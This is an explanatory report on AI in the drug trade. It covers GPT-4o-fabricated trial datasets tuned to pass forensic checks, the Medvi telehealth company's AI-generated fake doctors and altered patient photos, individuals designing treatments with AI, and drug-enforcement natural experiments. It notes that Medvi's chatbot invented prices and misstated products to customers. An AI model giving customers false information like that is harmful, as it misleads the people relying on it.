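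The data looked plausible at a glance but failed a proper check. Jack Wilkinson and Zewen Lu of the University of Manchester examined the file at the request of the journal *Nature*. They found many patients whose recorded sex did not match their names, and no relationship between patients' eyesight before and after surgery.

In a study published in 2025, Taloni and colleagues tested whether such flaws would persist. They had GPT-4o produce 12 datasets and ran 304 statistical checks on them, of which 103 (34%) found signs of fabrication. They then built a customized version of the model with instructions based on what the checks had caught. In 12 new datasets, only 14 of the 304 checks (5%) found signs of fabrication, and some of the datasets passed as authentic.

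GPT-4o is now an old model. Agents in late 2026 can write and run statistical software and revise their work repeatedly, so they could probably produce better fakes with less expert help. Investigators can use the same agents to check far more papers than a person could. But a check for statistical oddities works only if the forger has overlooked something, and forgers can learn what to look for from published checks.

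Readers are not much better at recognizing text. In 2023 Catherine Gao and colleagues asked reviewers to tell real abstracts from medical journals apart from ones ChatGPT had written. The reviewers caught 68% of the generated abstracts and wrongly flagged 14% of the real ones. At those rates, if one abstract in ten were fake, about two-thirds of the flagged abstracts would be genuine. Current models write more convincingly than the ChatGPT of that time. Even a perfect detector of AI writing would not show whether the patients existed, because an honest researcher may use an LLM to write up a real trial.

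None of these experiments tested whether fake data would get past a regulator. The researchers did not submit their datasets to journals, ethics boards or the FDA, and tested only whether forensic checks or reviewers could detect the fakes. A journal may require only a manuscript and a spreadsheet. To deceive the FDA, a company would also need hospitals, investigators and patient records that matched the data, because its inspectors can visit the trial sites and compare the records with what the company submitted.

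## AI in use: selling prescription drugs with almost no staff

The best-documented case of a company using AI to sell prescription drugs is Medvi, which offers weight-loss injections online. Its founder, Matthew Gallagher, had earlier run a wristwatch subscription business that never made a profit. He spent two months and $20,000 setting up Medvi, including its first month of marketing, and opened it in September 2024, according to a New York Times profile reprinted as The Star's *How AI helped 1 man (and his brother) build a US$1.8 billion* (2026). By the end of 2025, Medvi had 250,000 customers and $401 million in sales for the year. Its only employees were Gallagher and his younger brother. Reporters checked the revenue and profit against the company's financial records.

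Other figures in the coverage are less reliable. The $1.8 billion in the headline is a sales forecast for 2026, and Medvi has no official valuation. Gallagher said the company was taking in more than $3 million a day, or about $1.1 billion a year, so sales would have had to keep rising fast to meet the forecast. *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi* (Buntz, 2026) also mentions contract engineers, account managers and outside agencies, which the count of two employees leaves out.

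Medvi mainly sold compounded semaglutide and tirzepatide. It opened during the shortages that let pharmacies copy both drugs, but made most of its sales after the shortages ended.

### What AI did and what Medvi rented

Gallagher used ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to help build the website, and image and video generators to make the advertisements. He paid two companies, CareValidate and OpenLoop Health, for anything that required a medical or pharmacy licence. The companies connect a seller's customers with online doctors who can write prescriptions and with pharmacies that fill and ship them.

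| Task | At the start | As Medvi grew |
|---|---|---|
| Website and software | Gallagher with AI tools | Two contract engineers joined |
| Advertising | AI-generated text, images and video | Media agencies and affiliates as well |
| Customer service | A chatbot, with Gallagher's mobile phone as backup | Call services from OpenLoop and CareValidate as well |
| Law and accounts | An online legal site and AI accounting tools | A law firm and an accounting firm |
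| Prescribing, pharmacy and shipping | Rented | Rented |

The chatbot sometimes invented prices, which Gallagher honoured, and told customers that Medvi sold hair-loss drugs when it did not. When customers wanted to speak to a person, it transferred them to Gallagher, who took more than 1,000 calls before he arranged for the two platforms to handle such calls.

AI probably mattered most at the beginning, when it let Gallagher start without investors or staff. The original $20,000 would not have paid even one employee, at an average cost of $150,000 a year, for the two months it took to set up the company. Medvi could later have easily afforded 60 employees, as many as Gallagher's watch company had. They would have cost $9 million a year, or about 2% of Medvi's 2025 sales. But by the time he could afford people, he was already hiring outside firms for several of the tasks.

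Medvi also still had to pay to reach customers. An AI tool can produce a hundred versions of an advertisement for very little money, but Facebook charges to show them. Marketing was Medvi's second-largest expense, after the platforms' fees and ahead of software.

### Invented doctors and altered photographs

Medvi's advertising presented some strangers as its patients. The news site Futurism investigated the company in May 2025, and Dupré's *Sleaze at Scale* recounts what it found. Medvi's website showed a customer called "Michael P" who had supposedly lost 48 pounds. The photographs were of a Reddit user who had lost weight in the mid-2010s after giving up alcohol, and several websites had published them in 2017 and 2018. Medvi seems to have used AI to change his face. The pictures of "Sandra K", another supposed customer, came from a 2021 Newsweek article. The site also listed a doctor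 who told Futurism that he had no involvement with the company.

The Times reported that Gallagher later replaced these pictures with photographs of real customers. But in an archived copy of the site from March 2026, Dupré found a new "Michael P" and a new "Sandra K" who looked nothing like the old ones. The new Sandra's fingers merged into her phone, a typical flaw of AI-generated images.

The invented doctors appeared mostly on Facebook. On April 3, 2026, Buntz searched Meta's public ad library for "medvi" and found more than 5,000 active ads, many from pages named after apparently fictitious doctors. A "Dr. Robert Whitworth", who promoted an erectile dysfunction drug, listed a Montana address that does not seem to exist. Another page belonged to "Professor Albust Dongledore". Different doctors recited identical scripts. Business Insider traced one supposed doctor's profile to an Angolan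 phone number. After it questioned Gallagher, the number of active ads fell to about 2,800. The search also returns ads that Medvi did not place itself, and neither outlet counted how many featured an invented doctor.

Gallagher blamed affiliates, outside marketers who earn a commission for sending customers to a company. In a statement on April 8, he said that Medvi had only "recently become aware" of advertisements with what might be AI-generated doctors, and had now prohibited them. Affiliates may well have made many of these advertisements, but Gallagher told Business Insider that they accounted for "maybe 30%" of Medvi's advertising. He also said that the company already had a policy of either labelling such doctors or not using them, so it must have known about the practice in general. Dupré's *AI-Powered Drug Marketer Medvi Responds After Allegations About Fake Doctors and Patients*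 reports that, after the statement, a page of the company's main website still showed AI-generated doctors in Medvi lab coats.

Gallagher also compared the invented doctors to the stock photographs that advertisers have long used. The comparison is fair for an anonymous model in a white coat, but when a named doctor with a medical degree recommends a drug, viewers may think that a real professional has evaluated it.

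Nobody seems to have measured how common AI-generated doctors are in health advertising, or how many sales they produce. In December 2025, 35 state attorneys general complained to Meta about AI-generated before-and-after pictures in weight-loss advertisements, but their complaint doesn't measure how common such pictures are. In the nearest experiment, in 2023, Christopher Doss and colleagues showed Americans real and faked videos about climate change. Between 27% and 50% of people, depending on the group, could not tell them apart. Fakes have become more convincing since then, and people scrolling through Facebook are not looking for them. Even so, the experiment did not test whether a fake doctor sells more drugs than an honest advertisement.

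### What the FDA charged

The FDA sent Medvi a warning letter on February 20, 2026, six weeks before the Times profile, which did not mention it. The letter was about medvi.io, a Medvi-branded website, as it stood in December 2025. According to Buntz, the FDA's two main charges were that the site falsely suggested Medvi had compounded the drugs itself, partly by showing its name on the vials, and that phrases such as "Same active ingredient as Wegovy" falsely implied the FDA had approved or evaluated the products.

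Both are forms of misbranding under the law. FDA's *Join Josie* (2026), a letter sent to another seller the same day, cites two sections of the 1938 Act, one on misleading labels and one on misleading advertising of compounded drugs. Neither charge against Medvi concerned the invented doctors, the altered photographs, the quality of the drugs or the way clinicians prescribed them. The FDA added that there might be other violations, and that it could seize products or seek a court order if Medvi did not correct them.

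Medvi was one of 30 telehealth companies the FDA wrote to that day, according to a list by Moon, Alkire and Close. Fierce Pharma's *FDA ramps up crackdown on GLP-1 drug compounding* reports that the agency published the letters on March 3. When it announced them, the FDA said it had sent thousands of letters about misleading drug advertisements in six months, more than in the previous ten years.

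Gallagher says his company never received a letter and an affiliate ran medvi.io. However, the FDA addressed the letter to "MEDVi, LLC dba MEDVi" and listed one of the company's email addresses. Dupré also found that the homepage of medvi.org, which Gallagher accepts is his company's, showed the same misleading bottles in December 2025. The company removed them after the letter.

The letter, which carried no fine, thus had some effect, but it came late for a company growing this fast. Medvi's sales averaged $1.1 million a day in 2025. At that rate, it would have made more than $50 million in sales between the end of December and the date of the letter.

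### The lawsuits and the position in late 2026

In November 2025 a North Carolina customer sued OpenLoop and a compounding pharmacy, Triad Rx, over tirzepatide tablets bought through Medvi. Medvi is not a defendant. According to the complaint, the tablets could not have worked because digestive enzymes destroy tirzepatide before it can reach the blood. This is plausible, since only about 1% of the drug in Rybelsus, an approved semaglutide tablet, reaches the blood, even with an ingredient added to help absorption. Jon Slotkin, a neurosurgeon and hospital executive, suggested to Futurism that there was no evidence such tablets cause weight loss.

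A second suit, filed in California in March 2026, accuses Medvi of benefiting from affiliates' spam emails. It seeks $1,000 for each email on behalf of at least 100,000 people. If it succeeded in full, Medvi would owe at least $100 million, more than its 2025 profit of $65 million.

Medvi's products were still on sale that summer. *MEDVi QUAD ED Reviews 2026* (2026), a paid article from late June with affiliate links, promoted its erectile dysfunction drug, *Quad*, though this one openly stated that it was advertising. The FDA wrote to 25 more telehealth companies in June, some of which had told customers that their drugs came from an "FDA-approved pharmacy", according to Bloomberg Government's *FDA Warns Companies Over Misleading Claims of GLP-1 Copycats* (2026).

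The greater threat to Medvi may be the FDA's position on copies. In April 2026 the agency said that semaglutide with an added ingredient such as vitamin B12 may still count as a copy unless the prescriber documents a significant difference for that patient. If the FDA enforces this, sellers will need clinicians to justify each prescription, which is hard to do in bulk. In November the industry was still arguing over whether to allow such products. Parduhn (2026) reports in *‘Selling and marketing snake oil’* that supporters of compounding cite lower prices, wider access and patients who need an individual version, while experts at a health conference had serious concerns.

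### Done and Cerebral

Online companies have prescribed carelessly without generative AI. Done and Cerebral connected people with clinicians who could prescribe stimulants such as Adderall for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Both grew quickly after March 2020, when the US government let clinicians prescribe controlled drugs without first seeing the patient in person.

Done's founder, Ruthia He, received a six-year prison sentence for a scheme that unlawfully distributed 37 million Adderall pills (Pennic, 2026, *Done Global Executives Sentenced to Prison in $90M Online Adderall Fraud Case*). Prosecutors said Done pushed clinicians to prescribe stimulants to people who did not qualify, kept first appointments short and refused to pay for follow-up care. Cerebral avoided prosecution in 2024 by agreeing to pay more than $3.6 million over practices that encouraged unjustified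 stimulant prescriptions. It had also advertised aggressively, and in 2022 Instagram and TikTok removed some of its advertisements, which had linked ADHD to obesity.

Misleading advertisements and hurried online consultations were therefore common before Medvi existed. Done was worse in one respect, because its managers interfered with prescribing. Nobody has established that Medvi's managers did this, and its clinicians work through other companies.

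AI made it much cheaper to start such a business. Cerebral had raised hundreds of millions of dollars from investors by the end of 2021. Medvi raised nothing, yet its sales in one year were more than four times the $90 million at issue in the Done case. Much of that difference is because weight-loss injections cost more than Adderall and far more people want them.

The rented platforms may also explain Medvi's small staff as much as AI does. The North Carolina complaint describes at least a dozen nearly identical online shops that all sold the same tablets through OpenLoop. Medvi sold $200 million of products per employee, compared with about $1 million at Hims & Hers, which has 2,442 employees. The gap mostly reflects how much Medvi outsourced, because its figure leaves out the doctors, pharmacists and call handlers who served its customers.

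### More patients at the same gate

Medvi still uses prescribers, and according to its website, OpenLoop's clinicians decide whether each patient gets the drug. If they assess patients properly, Medvi has not bypassed them, even though the FDA has not approved the products. But their approval is a formality if they give it to nearly everyone. The share of applicants they refuse would help show which is true, but it is not public.

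Cheap marketing can weaken the protection that clinicians' screening provides, even if the clinicians are careful. Suppose they catch 90% of the people for whom a drug is unsuitable. If 1,000 such people apply, 100 get the drug. If better advertising brings in 10,000, then 1,000 get it, even though the clinicians are just as strict. They may also have less time for each patient.

AI makes it easy to open another online shop, but each one still depends on licensed clinicians and pharmacies, and a few platforms supply many of the shops. Hackers who broke into one of these platforms, OpenLoop, in January 2026 claimed to have taken the records of about 1.6 million patients, more than six times the number of customers Medvi had at the time. The authorities could therefore protect more people by closely supervising one such platform than by writing to dozens of its clients.

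No one knows whether Medvi's patients came to more harm than other companies' patients. Injected semaglutide and tirzepatide work, and Medvi charged as little as $179 for the first month, far less than the brand-name drugs cost most people without insurance in 2024. Many customers probably benefited, though those who bought the tablets probably wasted their money. Injury reports alone would not show whether Medvi's patients fared worse. If one user in 1,000 had a serious reaction regardless of the seller, 250 of Medvi's first 250,000 customers would have had one. Researchers would have to compare its patients with people who got the same drug at the same dose from a clinic or another website.

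Medvi is also famous because it succeeded, and nobody knows how many people have failed with $20,000 and the same AI tools.

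## AI in use: individuals who design their own treatments

In 2026 three men became known for using AI to design new treatments, whereas Medvi had used it to sell drugs that other companies had invented. Paul Conyngham, an Australian technology entrepreneur, wanted to save his dog. Douglas Yao makes experimental drugs in his garage in the United States. Alex Zhavoronkov, who runs the drug company Insilico Medicine, was the only volunteer in a trial of its new painkiller. Nothing published suggests that any of them evaded a regulator, but their experience gives some idea of what an evader would need besides AI.

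### A vaccine for one dog

Conyngham's rescue dog, Rosie, had mast cell cancer, which usually starts in the skin. Surgery, chemotherapy and immunotherapy had all failed, according to *mRNA疫苗太慢，狗主人痛失爱犬* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 新智元.

Conyngham decided to try a personalised cancer vaccine. Tumour cells carry mutations that make some of their proteins abnormal. A vaccine made of messenger RNA (mRNA) gives the body's cells instructions for making pieces of those proteins, so that the immune system learns to attack cells that have them. Each tumour has its own mutations, so somebody has to design a new vaccine for each patient.

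Reason's *Man Successfully Designs mRNA Vaccine To Treat His Dog's Cancer* reports that Rosie's owner paid a genomics centre at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) $3,000 to sequence the DNA of the dog and her tumour. He then used ChatGPT and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, to identify the abnormal proteins, and another chatbot, Grok, to design the vaccine. Therapeutic Innovation Australia's *The story behind the headlines* (2026) credits the genomics centre with the mutation analysis as well as the sequencing. Both accounts may be right, since finding the mutations and choosing which ones to target are separate steps, but it is unclear how much of the design AI did.

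UNSW's RNA Institute made the vaccine. Conyngham also needed ethics approval, and told *The Australian* that the "red tape was actually harder than the vaccine creation". He spent two hours a night for three months on a 100-page document, but still could not get permission for the UNSW researchers to inject Rosie. Rachel Allavena, who studies immunotherapy for dogs at the University of Queensland, already had an approval and let him use it, according to 虎嗅网's *为什么AI圈总是爆出“手搓新药”的神话* (2026), a sceptical article from a Chinese business site. Rosie got the injection in Brisbane in December 2025.

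Reason asks why ethicists were involved at all, since the vaccine could affect only Rosie and her owner had agreed to it. That is a fair point about the risk to others, but animal ethics committees protect the animal, and an owner desperate to save a dog may put it through a great deal. Still, three months is a very long wait for a dying dog. Conyngham could not skip the approval because the people able to make and inject the vaccine worked for universities that required it.

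The large tumour on Rosie's leg shrank by 50% to 75%, and she became much more active. Microscopy showed immune cells attacking the cancer. But 虎嗅网 reports that she was also taking a PD-1 inhibitor, a drug that stops tumours from switching off the immune system and can shrink them without a vaccine. Mast cell tumours also sometimes swell and shrink without treatment. Nobody can tell from one dog how much of the improvement came from the vaccine.

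Rosie's cancer came back, and in August 2026 Conyngham announced that she had died. He said he had lost her because he couldn't make the next vaccine fast enough. He may be right, but it is unclear how much the first vaccine helped, so nobody knows whether a second would have worked.

At the same time, he announced a company, Gamgee, which had raised $4 million in a round led by Founders Fund, the investment firm of Peter Thiel, who had also backed the company behind the St Kitts herpes vaccine. Rosie's treatment had taken a year and cost $20,000. Gamgee aims to design each vaccine within 48 hours and provide the whole treatment for $2,000. It is starting a trial of 30 dogs with the two universities, and more than 300 dogs are on its waiting list. Every dog in the trial will apparently get a vaccine, so there may be no comparison group.

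### Yao's garage laboratory

In June 2026 Yao said on X that he had used ChatGPT and automated equipment to develop a possible Alzheimer's drug for a thousandth of the usual cost. In September he showed a vial of yellow powder and said it was a schizophrenia drug that ChatGPT had designed and he had made at home. *Man Announces That He Has Synthesized a New Schizophrenia Treatment* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Yao as saying that he has designed several thousand molecules with AI, taught himself the chemistry and made about a hundred of them.

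He has a doctorate in computational biology from Harvard and has published more than ten papers in leading journals, according to 虎嗅网. He has transferred the patents on the Alzheimer's drug to his own company, Pace Pharmaceuticals, and in 2025 he wrote that he needed to raise money for the work.

The evidence for the Alzheimer's drug is at a very early stage. A paper on the company's website, by Yao and a co-author, reports that the drug reduced memory impairment in mice given scopolamine, a drug that temporarily impairs memory. The mice did not have Alzheimer's, which destroys brain cells over many years. Donepezil, an existing Alzheimer's drug, can also counteract scopolamine, but it eases symptoms without stopping the disease. Yao's schizophrenia drug is newer, and he has announced no results from it.

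Yao says he is testing his compounds in cells and mice, and does not mention giving any to a person. He has therefore not reached the stage where the FDA would have to approve a trial. He may not have needed animal ethics approval either, because the US Animal Welfare Act does not cover mice bred for research.

Of the three men, Yao comes closest to the outsider who could ignore regulators. Conyngham depended on two universities, but Yao can make a drug without anyone else's consent, and the FDA would probably never find out if he or a friend took it. He does have a financial reason to comply, because his patents are worth little unless a regulator eventually approves the drugs. A person who only wanted to treat a sick relative would not have that reason.

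### A trial with one volunteer

Insilico is listed in Hong Kong and had revenue of about $106 million in the first half of 2026. Nexithon Technologies' *The CEO Swallowed His Own AI-Designed Painkiller* (2026) describes the trial in detail. One of Insilico's AI systems found a protein that seemed to be involved in pain, and another designed a molecule to act on it. Chemists then made the drug, ISM9528, and tested it on cells and animals, as Geekweek Interia's *AI stworzyła lek przeciwbólowy* (2026) explains.

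In late October 2026 Zhavoronkov went to a clinic in Abu Dhabi, where staff ran electric current into his ankle, put his hands in ice water and spread capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies burn, on his torso. Over nine days he took three increasing doses of the drug, and staff drew his blood 32 times. Abu Dhabi's Department of Health and the national regulator, the Emirates Drug Establishment, had approved the study, which is registered as NCT07932041 with an expected enrolment of one person.

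Insilico told investors about the first human dose in a November 17 notice, *英矽智能完成AI驱动的非鸦片类止痛候选药物ISM9528探索性试验首例人体给药* (2026). Zhavoronkov signed the notice, which gave the trial's purpose as testing the drug in healthy adult volunteers and did not mention that he was the volunteer. The company made his role public in a December 3 press release, *英矽智能完成ISM9528首次人体临床给药* (2026).

The company says that Zhavoronkov tolerated the drug, and that its level in his blood rose with the dose and halved in about nine hours. It has published no evidence that the drug relieves pain. His own impression of the pain would be poor evidence, because he knew what he was taking, runs the company that makes it and had no placebo for comparison.

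Publicity for Insilico Medicine's painkiller ISM9528 began before its trial. Drug Target Review's *Insilico Medicine nominates ISM9528 non-opioid chronic pain candidate using AI* reported that the drug had outperformed morphine in some preclinical tests. *Abu Dhabi scientists use AI to develop pain killer* (Al Nowais, 2026) reported on October 16, before anyone had taken the drug, that Insilico's president called the early results "unprecedented". But painkillers with promising early results often disappoint. Drug Discovery News' *Can AI uncover a new path to non-opioid pain relief* notes that Vertex gave up on one non-opioid painkiller after poor results in patients, and that Eli Lilly shelved two.

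One volunteer is also too few to test safety. A side effect that occurs in one person in ten has a 90% chance of not appearing in a single volunteer. With 60 volunteers, that chance falls to about 0.2%. Insilico normally runs larger trials itself. Its *英矽智能完成AI驱动的NLRP3抑制剂ISM8969 I期临床试验首例人体给药* (2026) describes an ordinary first trial of a different drug, which the company began in Australia in June 2026. The trial compares the drug with a placebo and is due to enrol 100 people, 20 of them obese and at risk of heart disease.

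Peter Pitts, a former FDA official, told the *Wall Street Journal* that early tests on one person can help companies drop bad drugs before spending much on them, but that self-experimentation is risky and cannot replace formal trials. Zhavoronkov was already routinely testing his company's products on himself in 2016, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Biotech companies now using CEOs as human guinea pigs for new drugs* (2016).

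Insilico stresses that the first human dose of ISM9528 was announced only four months after the company chose the molecule for development in July. This was faster than expected, since Semafor's *Abu Dhabi lab advances AI search for non-opioid painkillers* (2026) had reported that month that human trials would start by 2027. But the AI had already designed the molecule by July, and the four months were spent preparing the drug for human use and getting permission. The speed may therefore owe more to a small trial and quick regulators than to AI.

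Insilico's choice of Abu Dhabi was lawful. The company has a laboratory there, and it did not circumvent the local authorities, who knew about the trial and agreed to it. It is unclear whether the FDA would have allowed the same trial. The authorities were keen to attract the company. Insilico Medicine's *Generative AI Leap* describes how the company announced an earlier drug jointly with the Emirates Drug Establishment, and a senior Department of Health official helped to cut the ribbon. Both bodies had an interest in the painkiller's success, though that doesn't show that either reviewed it carelessly.

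### The cancer vaccine that passed Phase 3

In August 2026 a personalised mRNA cancer vaccine succeeded in a Phase 3 trial for the first time, IFLScience reported in *For The First Time Ever, A Personalized mRNA Cancer Vaccine Has Cleared* (2026). Steenhuysen wrote in *'A monumental leap forward'* (2026) that it could lead to a wave of similar treatments. The vaccine, from Merck and Moderna, is for people with melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Its makers sequence each patient's tumour and use software to choose up to 34 targets, much as Conyngham tried to do for Rosie.

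The companies published the full results in October. Cara (2026), in *These Melanoma Patients Got a Vaccine Made for Their Own Tumors*, reports that 82% of patients who got the vaccine with Keytruda, a standard immunotherapy drug, were cancer-free two years later. They were substantially less likely to relapse than patients who got Keytruda alone, and are probably living longer. Keytruda is a PD-1 inhibitor, the kind of drug Rosie reportedly took. Because both groups received it, the researchers could attribute the difference to the vaccine.

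The 82% figure by itself would not have shown that the vaccine worked. If, for example, the vaccine halved the risk of relapse from 36% to 18%, 64 of every 100 patients would stay free of cancer on Keytruda alone, and 82 would on both treatments. Most of those 82 would have stayed well without the vaccine. A patient is only about 1.3 times as likely to stay well if the vaccine works as if it does nothing, so one success is very weak evidence that it works.

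The trial does not show that Rosie's vaccine worked, either. Surgeons had already removed the patients' tumours, and the vaccine was meant to stop the cancer from returning, whereas Rosie still had a large tumour. Merck and Moderna also chose the vaccine's targets by a method they had tested on many patients.

### Outsiders or experts?

虎嗅网 disputes supporters' view that Conyngham and Yao prove AI has opened drug design to ordinary people. It argues that neither is ordinary, that large teams were behind Rosie's vaccine, and that everyone involved had something to sell. Conyngham had 17 years' experience in machine learning and could process 320 gigabytes of genetic data himself. He also entered a field where professionals had already done most of the science. *Cancer vaccines based on mRNA advance, despite US cuts* (Steenhuysen, 2026) reports that researchers presented more than 130 studies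 of mRNA cancer vaccines at one cancer conference in June 2026.

| | Rosie's vaccine | Yao's drugs | Insilico's painkiller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Chatbots and AlphaFold, with help from a genomics centre | ChatGPT, directed by a trained biologist | The company's own AI systems |
| Manufacture | A university institute | Yao himself | Company chemists |
| Permission | A professor's existing ethics approval | Not yet needed for human use | Two government authorities |
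| Best evidence | A smaller tumour in one dog taking two treatments | Mice with temporary memory loss | Blood levels in one healthy man |

The sceptics are mostly right about these three cases. Insilico's is not evidence about outsiders, since designing drugs is the company's business. But AI seems to have helped the other two work outside their own fields. Conyngham knew about machine learning but had no biology degree, and Yao knew biology but had to learn how to make drugs. It is hard to know how much AI helped, because Conyngham also had advice from professors and Yao might have learned the chemistry from textbooks.

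AI has probably extended drug design from specialists to capable people in neighbouring fields who have plenty of time. That would fit the controlled tests, in which AI helped medical students much more than it helped novices in a laboratory. Far more people have Conyngham's technical background than design vaccines. He relied on 2025 AI models, and a similar project would probably take less skill with current ones.

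These cases may also make people who design their own treatments seem more law-abiding than they are. All three men announced their work and had companies to promote, which gave them reasons to stay within the law. Someone who designed a drug and quietly took it would not have made the news.

### Where the time and money went

Sequencing cost only $3,000 of the $20,000 Conyngham spent, and Reason notes that one company plans to offer whole genomes for $100. Even if sequencing and design had been free, he would still have needed a laboratory to make the vaccine and a vet to inject it. The $20,000 may not include the full cost of the university researchers' time or their publicly supported equipment.

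Yao made about a hundred compounds on folding tables, but Conyngham, though skilled in computing, had to ask an institute to make one vaccine. A laboratory that makes such vaccines can insist on seeing an approval first, which gives regulators a means of control they lack over drugs people can make at home. This could change if companies began making personalised vaccines to order without asking how customers planned to use them.

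Clinical testing remained slow. 新智元 reports that the software for the melanoma vaccine picks a patient's targets within hours, but the Phase 3 trial began in 2023 and took three years to produce a result. Insilico's most advanced drug, rentosertib, is now in a Phase 3 trial in China that follows patients for 52 weeks. As of July 2026, according to 虎嗅网, no company had won approval for a drug with both an AI-discovered target and an AI-designed molecule.

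## Natural experiments on enforcement

Nobody can run a randomized trial of a police crackdown, so the best evidence on enforcement comes from natural experiments. A sudden change in law or supply lets researchers compare outcomes before and after it, or between places it affected more and less. Most of the good natural experiments concern illegal drugs. Methamphetamine users differ from people who inject retatrutide, but sellers of either drug need ingredients, customers and a way to take money, and they look for a replacement when the authorities take one of these away.

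### Cutting off ingredients

In 1995 the US government closed two companies that supplied more than half of the ingredients American producers used to make methamphetamine. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) found that the closures tripled the drug's price and cut its purity from 90% to 20%. They also reduced amphetamine-related hospital admissions by 50% and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55%.

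The price returned to its earlier level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests were close to their earlier levels within 18 months. If hospital admissions recovered at a steady rate, the closures prevented about as many as would normally occur in four and a half months. This was a large but temporary benefit from acting against two companies.

Restricting pharmacies did much less. In the mid-2000s many states limited sales of cold medicines that contained the same ingredients. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, used differences in when the states' laws took effect to estimate that the laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36%, but found no sign that people used less of the drug. Home laboratories depended on pharmacies, but large producers bought their ingredients elsewhere. A later study estimated that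 the laws more than doubled the cost of making methamphetamine in the United States, but that extra imports from Mexico offset 62% to 83% of the effect on its price.

Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, in *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*, reviewed 26 studies of 37 precursor controls and judged 14 of the controls effective, though the results varied greatly.

| Measure | Drug | Main effect | How long it lasted |
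|---|---|---|---|
| US controls on key chemicals, 1989 | Heroin | Price up 93%, purity down 40% | Two to five years |
| US limits on retail purchases, 2000 | Methamphetamine | No fall in supply or use | – |
| US control of one refining chemical, 2006 | Cocaine | Price doubled, use in the past year down 32% | Little recovery after eight years |
| Closure of a Mexican supplier, 2007 | Methamphetamine | Use in the past year in the US down 35% | Partial recovery by 2013 |

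The rules that failed mostly covered chemicals that producers weren't using, affected only small producers, or restricted ingredients that were easy to get elsewhere. Methamphetamine supplies usually recovered faster than those of heroin and cocaine, probably because methamphetamine makers can change ingredients and move operations more easily.

The cocaine result is hard to believe. The rule applied to a single chemical in the United States, and Colombia was cracking down on cocaine in the same years, which could explain some of the fall. Giommoni and his co-authors suggest looking at other countries that import South American cocaine, since they should have had a similar shortage. About a dozen of the 26 studies also come from one research team, and critics have found inconsistencies in its work, including its assumptions about when each measure would take effect. The findings on the 1995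 closures are better supported, because separate teams found large, short-lived effects in several kinds of data.

### When users switch to something worse

Closing a route can also do harm if people replace the drug with a more dangerous one. OxyContin, a slow-release opioid painkiller, was one of the most widely misused prescription drugs in the United States because people could crush the pills to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 its manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, replaced the original pills with a version that was hard to crush. Misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40% over the next four years.

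Heroin deaths more than tripled over the same period, from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, tested whether the new pill was responsible. The change happened everywhere at once, so they compared states where many people had misused OxyContin with states where few had. The two groups had nearly identical heroin death rates before 2010, but afterwards deaths rose much faster in the states with more misuse.

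In their simplest estimate, each additional percentage point of earlier misuse led to 2.2 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people in 2013. Misuse ranged from 0.26% of people in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island, so the new pill would have caused about two more heroin deaths per 100,000 in Rhode Island than in Illinois. They extended their results to the whole country and attributed as much as 80% of the rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013 to the new pill.

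Other policies changed around 2010 too. Florida, for example, closed many clinics that prescribed opioids carelessly. But the result held without Florida, and OxyContin misuse predicted the rise in heroin deaths, while painkiller misuse in general did not. Heroin use was already growing before 2010, as some doctors have objected, but that doesn't explain why deaths rose so sharply just after the pill changed, and most in the states where people had misused it most.

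The new pill had no clear effect on total overdose deaths up to 2013. The estimates for prescription opioids are much less precise than those for heroin, so the change may have somewhat raised or lowered total deaths. It may also have stopped some people from becoming addicted, a benefit that would have taken longer to appear. But Powell and Pacula revisited the question in 2021 with later data and found that overall overdose deaths had grown faster in the states with the most OxyContin misuse, as illegal fentanyl replaced heroin.

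Drug-policy experts call this pattern the "balloon" effect, because pressure in one place makes the problem bulge in another. Alpert told the American Economic Association that treating addiction might work better than disrupting the supply of a single drug. Substitution isn't inevitable. Giommoni and his co-authors found no evidence that people switched to other drugs when methamphetamine, cocaine or heroin became scarce.

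For medicines, the effect of a crackdown therefore depends on what people would use instead. If people can no longer buy retatrutide, a crackdown would protect those who get a prescription for tirzepatide but could harm those who buy a less familiar peptide from the same website. Price affects which they choose, because many people turned to the grey market when they couldn't afford an approved drug.

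### Changing the molecule

Sellers can also replace a banned drug with a chemically similar one. Many drug laws list forbidden substances by name, so a slightly altered molecule stays legal until the authorities add it to the list. In 2014, the European Union's drug monitoring agency recorded 101 new drugs. Shops sold many of these drugs as "legal highs" and labelled them "not for human consumption", much as peptide sellers do now. Each ban gave sellers a reason to introduce a new drug whose effects nobody had studied.

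The United Kingdom responded with the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016, which bans the supply of almost anything people take for its effect on the mind, apart from exempt products such as alcohol, caffeine and medicines. In a review two years later, the Home Office found that more than 300 shops had closed or stopped selling the drugs. The share of people aged 16 to 24 in England and Wales who had used these drugs in the past year fell from 2.6% to 1.2%.

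Deaths in England and Wales involving these drugs fell from 123 in 2016 to 61 in 2017, then rose to 125 in 2018. Street dealers had taken over much of the trade, and use remained common among prisoners and homeless people. The Act probably deterred casual buyers, who would not go to a dealer, more than people dependent on the drugs. This is only a comparison of years before and after the Act, so other changes may have affected the numbers.

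China banned all fentanyl-related drugs as a class in May 2019. Before then, Chinese sellers often altered the molecule to avoid existing bans and mailed the product directly to American buyers. Direct shipments fell sharply after the ban, but Mexican criminal groups then took over most of the supply, making fentanyl from ingredients often bought in China. US deaths involving synthetic opioids, mainly fentanyl, rose from about 36,000 in 2019 to about 75,000 in 2023. The ban did not produce a lasting shortage, though it may not have caused the rise in deaths, since the Mexican trade was already growing and the pandemic also disrupted treatment.

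Some producers also moved to nitazenes, a chemically different family of opioids that the fentanyl ban did not cover. Some nitazenes are stronger than fentanyl. China banned the whole class in 2025.

AI systems that design molecules could make it even easier to evade bans that list substances by name. They matter less legally for medicines, because the FDA's approval requirement already works like a very broad class-wide ban, and altering a peptide does not make it lawful to sell. An unfamiliar variant could still get past laboratory tests that detect only known drugs. Enforcement is the greater difficulty, since more than 100 companies appear to sell retatrutide despite the approval requirement.

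### Cutting off payment

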